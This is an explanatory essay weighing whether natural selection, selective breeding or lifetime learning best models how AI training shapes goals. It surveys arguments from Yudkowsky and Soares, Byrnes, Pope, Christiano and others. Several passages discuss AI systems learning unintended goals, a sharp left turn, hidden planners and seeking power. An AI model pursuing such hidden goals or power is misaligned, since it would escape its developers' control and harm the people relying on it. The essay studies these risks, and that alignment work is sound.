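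They put more weight on information. By their account, natural selection could add only a handful of bits to the human genome in each generation, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If one child in four grows up to have children, and these are always the best-adapted quarter, selection adds two bits, because picking out a quarter answers two yes-or-no questions. In reality, deaths are often bad luck, which lowers the figure. All the information selection has accumulated must also fit into 3 billion DNA letters, or around 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive.

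Gradient descent calculates a slope for each of billions or trillions of parameters for each batch of text. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that it can learn much more from a thousand batches than natural selection writes into genes in a thousand generations. Counting slopes exaggerates the gap, because slopes from the same batch aren't independent. A model can't learn more from a batch than the part of the text it failed to predict. If the model gave each correct next word a probability of one in eight, each word would carry three bits, and a batch of a million words would carry at most three million. That is still several hundred thousand times the handful of bits that natural selection writes into genes in a generation.

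A further difference is depth. Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 language model, has 126 layers that each do about four operations in sequence, so it takes at most about 500 steps in a row to produce a word. Yudkowsky and Soares's "wild guess" is that such a model is a huge collection of fairly shallow patterns, though they say the AIs of 2025 seemed less shallow.

They think the conclusion stands because the information bottleneck explains why people are kind. Our ancestors did better if they looked like good friends, and the simplest way for a few genes to build a creature that looks like a good friend was to build one that is. The genome was too small to hold a complete guide to lying. A model trained by gradient descent can hold enormous numbers of conversational patterns, so gradient descent doesn't need this shortcut. The model can learn to predict what people say about betraying a friend without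 becoming loyal, just as it can learn to predict what drunk people say without becoming drunk.

This is a good reply to anyone who hopes that AIs will become kind because humans did. But it also weakens the original argument, because the same bottleneck probably helps explain why people don't want to spread their genes. A genome too small to hold a guide to lying would also have little room to specify the concept of genetic fitness, which nobody had until recently. A language model learns that concept from its training text. So the more the two processes differ, the less we can learn from the human case about how often training will produce unintended goals.

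Yudkowsky has a separate reason to expect wrong goals, which Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, quotes from an earlier essay. Training corrects a false belief because it leads to wrong predictions, but it doesn't correct a wrong goal that leads to the right behaviour on every training example. Yudkowsky expects this of any outer process roughly like natural selection or gradient descent. His reason applies to a single network as much as to a population.

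Yudkowsky and Soares also write that both processes "blindly adjust inner parameters". Neither process involves any understanding of how its result works inside. The argument depends only on this kind of blindness, so it doesn't matter that a gradient step isn't blind in the way mutation is.

### Changing genomes and changing minds

Natural selection affects brains only indirectly. It changes which genes are common, the genes influence how a brain grows, and the brain then learns for years. A gradient step directly changes the parameters that produce a model's behaviour.

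*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a LessWrong post, mainly objects that evolution produces a type of organism, while a training run produces a particular AI. It argues that no genome could reliably make every adult who grows from it, in any surroundings, care above all about something as abstract as genetic fitness, though some possible brains would. The failure of genes to produce such brains is therefore very weak evidence that training will fail, because training works on the equivalent of the brain itself. The human case would be a fair warning to somebody who tried to give an AI its goals only by choosing its architecture and training settings, but nobody is trying to do that.

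This objection is about how directly the process changes the thing that behaves, so it doesn't depend on whether there is one lineage or many. *Neuroevolution* can use a population and blind mutation, yet it changes a network's parameters directly. Conversely, developers could use gradient descent to adjust a short list of settings from which a program grows a network. That process would have one lineage and directed changes, but only indirect control over the network.

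In MacAskill's version of the argument, developers can shape an individual mind in detail throughout training, instead of picking among minds that grew from random genomes. This version does depend on change being directed rather than blind, and partly on there being one lineage rather than many.

Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) relies most on the population. Most of what a generation of animals learns is lost when it dies, though children learn some of it from their parents. Selection then slightly shifts the balance of traits across the species. Learning in one life doesn't change the genes passed to the next, whereas each training step starts from everything the network has already learned. Pope is in effect contrasting a variational process with a transformational one.

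People disagree about how much directness helps with goals. One supporter of this objection says that developers who control the data can directly shape a network's circuits. Oliver Sourbut, whose limit result derives gradient steps from tiny mutations, thinks this is much too strong. He points out that post-training often places a second network between the developers and the model, which learns to predict which answers people prefer and supplies the reward. Any mistakes the second network makes become part of the training.

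Even without a second network, a gradient step acts directly only on the parameters. Its slopes measure how each parameter affects the loss, not which parameters hold a goal or what that goal is. The network whose goal was round gold objects could learn an exception for buttons even under the most direct training. Direct training therefore makes it much easier to change what a model does on the training examples, but does less to determine why the model does it.

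### Selective breeding

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considers natural selection a fairly weak analogy for AI training, mainly because developers can deliberately shape training. He thinks animal breeding is closer. If someone bred people to be friendly and willing to accept correction, he would expect them to stay that way across the current range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly people ran the breeding carefully, he thinks it might break down only at abilities far beyond ours.

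Dogs are the encouraging example. Compared with wolves, they have smaller adrenal glands and lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and they release the bonding hormone oxytocin when they see a human face. Dog breeders controlled both the environment and the criteria for success, as AI developers do.

*The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, discusses breeding's failures as well as its successes. When experimenters selected insects for small group size, they got insects that ate larvae rather than ones that bred less. When they selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop, they got more aggressive hens, which made their neighbours less productive. Suppose ten hens lay 250 eggs each, and then one becomes a bully who lays 260 while the other nine drop to 240. The coop's total falls from 2,500 to 2,420, but a breeder selecting the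 best individual layer would still choose the bully.

The optimist answers that a breeder who had thought carefully about the selection pressure could have foreseen both results. That seems right about the hens, at least in hindsight. The hens' failure also requires rivals. A network that trains alone can't lower its loss by making other networks worse, so the lesson doesn't apply to an ordinary training run. It would apply if developers trained several AIs together and scored each against the others.

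Another example doesn't depend on rivals. In a reply to Christiano, a MIRI staff member, who stressed that the answer was a personal one, asked why tigers are orange. Their prey, such as deer, are bad at telling orange from green, so an orange tiger is well hidden from them, though it is conspicuous to us. Selection controlled how tigers looked to deer and left their appearance to other animals free to vary. By the same reasoning, training controls the features of a model that developers measure, and the model may be strange in ways they don't measure. The staff member adds that breeders start from a dog, whose basic character is already settled, while developers start with far fewer constraints.

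Still, developers can supply far more supervision than breeders, who could not breed an animal to speak perfect English. The dialogue's optimist points out that a language model learns from billions of examples of the right output, while a breeder can only choose some animals over others.

Dense supervision may not reach the cases that matter most, though. One critic of the breeding comparison says that an AI will go from a narrow set of options as a chat assistant to a very wide one, which might include taking power, and that nobody can convincingly test in advance how it would behave then. Similarly, a person told that they were emperor of the galaxy probably wouldn't believe it, so their response wouldn't show what they would do in the job.

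The case for comparing gradient descent to selective breeding rather than natural selection rests on who sets the standard and how closely they watch the results. The mechanism of breeding is no closer to gradient descent, because breeding, like natural selection, acts on a population and relies on mostly blind mutation, whereas gradient descent makes directed changes to a single model.

### Learning within a lifetime

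Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also works on neuroscience, thinks critics should make the comparison at a different level. He says in a reply to CuriousApe11 on LessWrong that evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm, including the brain's architecture and its system of rewards, which then runs during each person's life.

He developed the idea in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, where AGI means AI with general intelligence like a person's. He matches the human genome with the code people write to train an agent, learning during a lifetime with the training run, and an adult's thoughts and actions with the trained agent. In this analogy, the engineers who write the code take the place of evolution, so evolution has no counterpart within training.

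Byrnes takes the evolution analogy to have three parts. An outer algorithm searches for an inner one, the outer algorithm does most of the design work, and the inner algorithm alone is the finished intelligence. He doubts that anyone will build AGI in a way that fits all three. People, for example, keep learning while they think about a hard question, and don't need several more generations of evolution to answer it.

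When a child eats ice cream, finds it rewarding, and learns to want it again, her brain changes but she remains the same child. No one has to reproduce or be eliminated for this to happen. The change is transformational and keeps what the child has acquired, so it resembles a training run in both respects.

| Process | What changes | One or many | New variation | What sets the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
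| Natural selection | Mix of genomes | Many | Blind | Surroundings, including rivals |
| Selective breeding | Mix of genomes | Many | Mostly blind | The breeder |
| Lifetime learning | One brain | One | Partly directed | Innate drives and experience |
| Gradient descent | One network's parameters | One | Directed | Loss and data that developers choose |

The comparison with lifetime learning has weak points too. A person's innate rewards are fixed, and some of them encourage cruelty or cheating, whereas developers can choose what to reward. Brains may not use gradients. Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, among others, give lifetime learning a smaller role, and Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to their view than to his. The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* would also dispute that engineers do the designing, because they write the training code but gradient descent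 works out the details of the program inside the network, and nobody understands that program well.

Byrnes's objection is about one lineage versus many, because he replaces evolution, which needs a population, with a process that doesn't. But he says the general lesson about goals still holds. A system trained with a reward won't necessarily have the explicit goal of maximizing that reward, and it may not even know what the reward is.

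He imagines a designer called Ev, who wants people to leave many descendants and builds the first humans 100,000 years ago. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and sensible drives, such as a dislike of injury and a taste for sugar. She then leaves, and returns to find people drinking cola, exploring video-game landscapes from the sofa, and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. Although Ev designed every drive herself, she would have found it hard to predict what people would care about.

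The story is invented, so it isn't evidence of how often designers get goals they didn't intend. But it can replace premise 1 without changing the other premises. The argument that designers may get such goals therefore still works without natural selection.

### Changing every parameter at once

Most critics of the analogy think the differences between training and evolution should make training turn out better, but one LessWrong commenter finds those differences worrying. The commenter says natural selection can change only one thing at a time, and each change has to be useful by itself before it can spread. Gradient descent adjusts all the parameters together, so it might build a complicated mechanism whose parts are useless separately, such as a dangerous planner with its own aims.

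Other commenters reply that a single mutation can have many effects, and that each gradient step also has to be an improvement. Gradient descent changes all the parameters at once, but it calculates each slope with the others held fixed, so it can miss an improvement that requires changing two parameters together. Suppose a network multiplies its input by u and then by v, the correct output equals the input, and both weights are 0. With an input of 1, the loss is 1. Raising both weights to 0.1 would lower the loss to about 0.98, but raising either one alone wouldn't change it. Both slopes are therefore zero, and gradient descent leaves the weights at 0.

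Training avoids this because networks start from random weights, which are almost never exactly zero. If both weights were 0.01, both slopes would be about −0.02, and as each weight grew, it would make the other more useful. Parts that do almost nothing can therefore improve together.

The commenter's picture of selection is also too restrictive. In a species that reproduces sexually, many mutations can spread at the same time. Yudkowsky and Soares note that natural selection can produce whole new ways of building an organism, while gradient descent fills in the details of an architecture that people have fixed. So each process could probably reach mechanisms that the other couldn't.

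This objection rests mainly on directed change, not on whether there is a population, because having a separate slope for each parameter makes such coordinated steps possible. Whether the extra reach of these steps produces hidden planners depends on whether training rewards small steps toward them, as in Carlsmith's example of a goal with a longer horizon.

### The argument without the population

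A comment on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* restates the argument without evolution. If we adjust a complicated thing until its loss is low, we can't tell from the low loss how it achieves it, so we can't confidently infer what it will do in situations unlike its training. The post itself accepts the weak claim that selecting things for meeting a standard can produce things that have other goals.

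The network that went right instead of getting the coin is better evidence of this mismatch than humans are, because gradient descent trained it and the experimenters could test what it had learned. The human case shows that the mismatch can also happen in a creature with general intelligence, which no experiment with a small video game can do.

Even in humans, the mismatch between what evolution selected for and what people want depends partly on how we describe each. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* says that most people do want there to be future people like themselves, and that passing on genes amounts to passing on one's traits. A commenter answers that people have more babies than chance would produce but far fewer than they could. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* compares our ancestors to a farmer's cows. We say the farmer breeds cows for milk, not for fitness, so we could equally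 say that selection favoured people who mated, found food, made allies and avoided disease. People still want most of those things.

The population does matter here, because fitness is defined only within a population and isn't something a person does. A loss is defined for a single network, and developers usually choose it to track behaviour they can describe, such as giving correct answers. So it isn't very surprising that people didn't acquire a goal about the future frequency of their own genes. It would be more surprising, and more worrying, if a network with ample data learned to give correct answers but cared about something else entirely. That can still happen, but the human case is little evidence of how often it does.

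More detailed predictions from evolution lose more support, such as the prediction that AIs will have a few crude drives like the human taste for sugar. People evolved that taste partly because a small genome had to build a brain that didn't yet know anything about nutrition, and a language model has neither limitation.

Soares also predicts a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to new fields while its good behaviour doesn't. The precedent is humans, who went from foraging to moon landings faster than natural selection could adjust their wants. Pope thinks current training lacks the slack that allowed this, because gradient descent keeps correcting the same system that is learning. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* interprets Ev's long absence as that slack. On this view, the danger comes from learning without close supervision, whether or not any generations pass,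 so developers would restore the slack if they left even a single AI to learn by itself for a long time.

The evolution analogy depends most on a population when it is used to predict that AIs will want to copy themselves or gain power because evolved creatures do. Natural selection rewards replication by definition, whereas MacAskill points out that developers can train against a desire to replicate or gain power. An AI might still seek power because power is useful for almost any other goal, but that argument is about which plans work and doesn't depend on natural selection.
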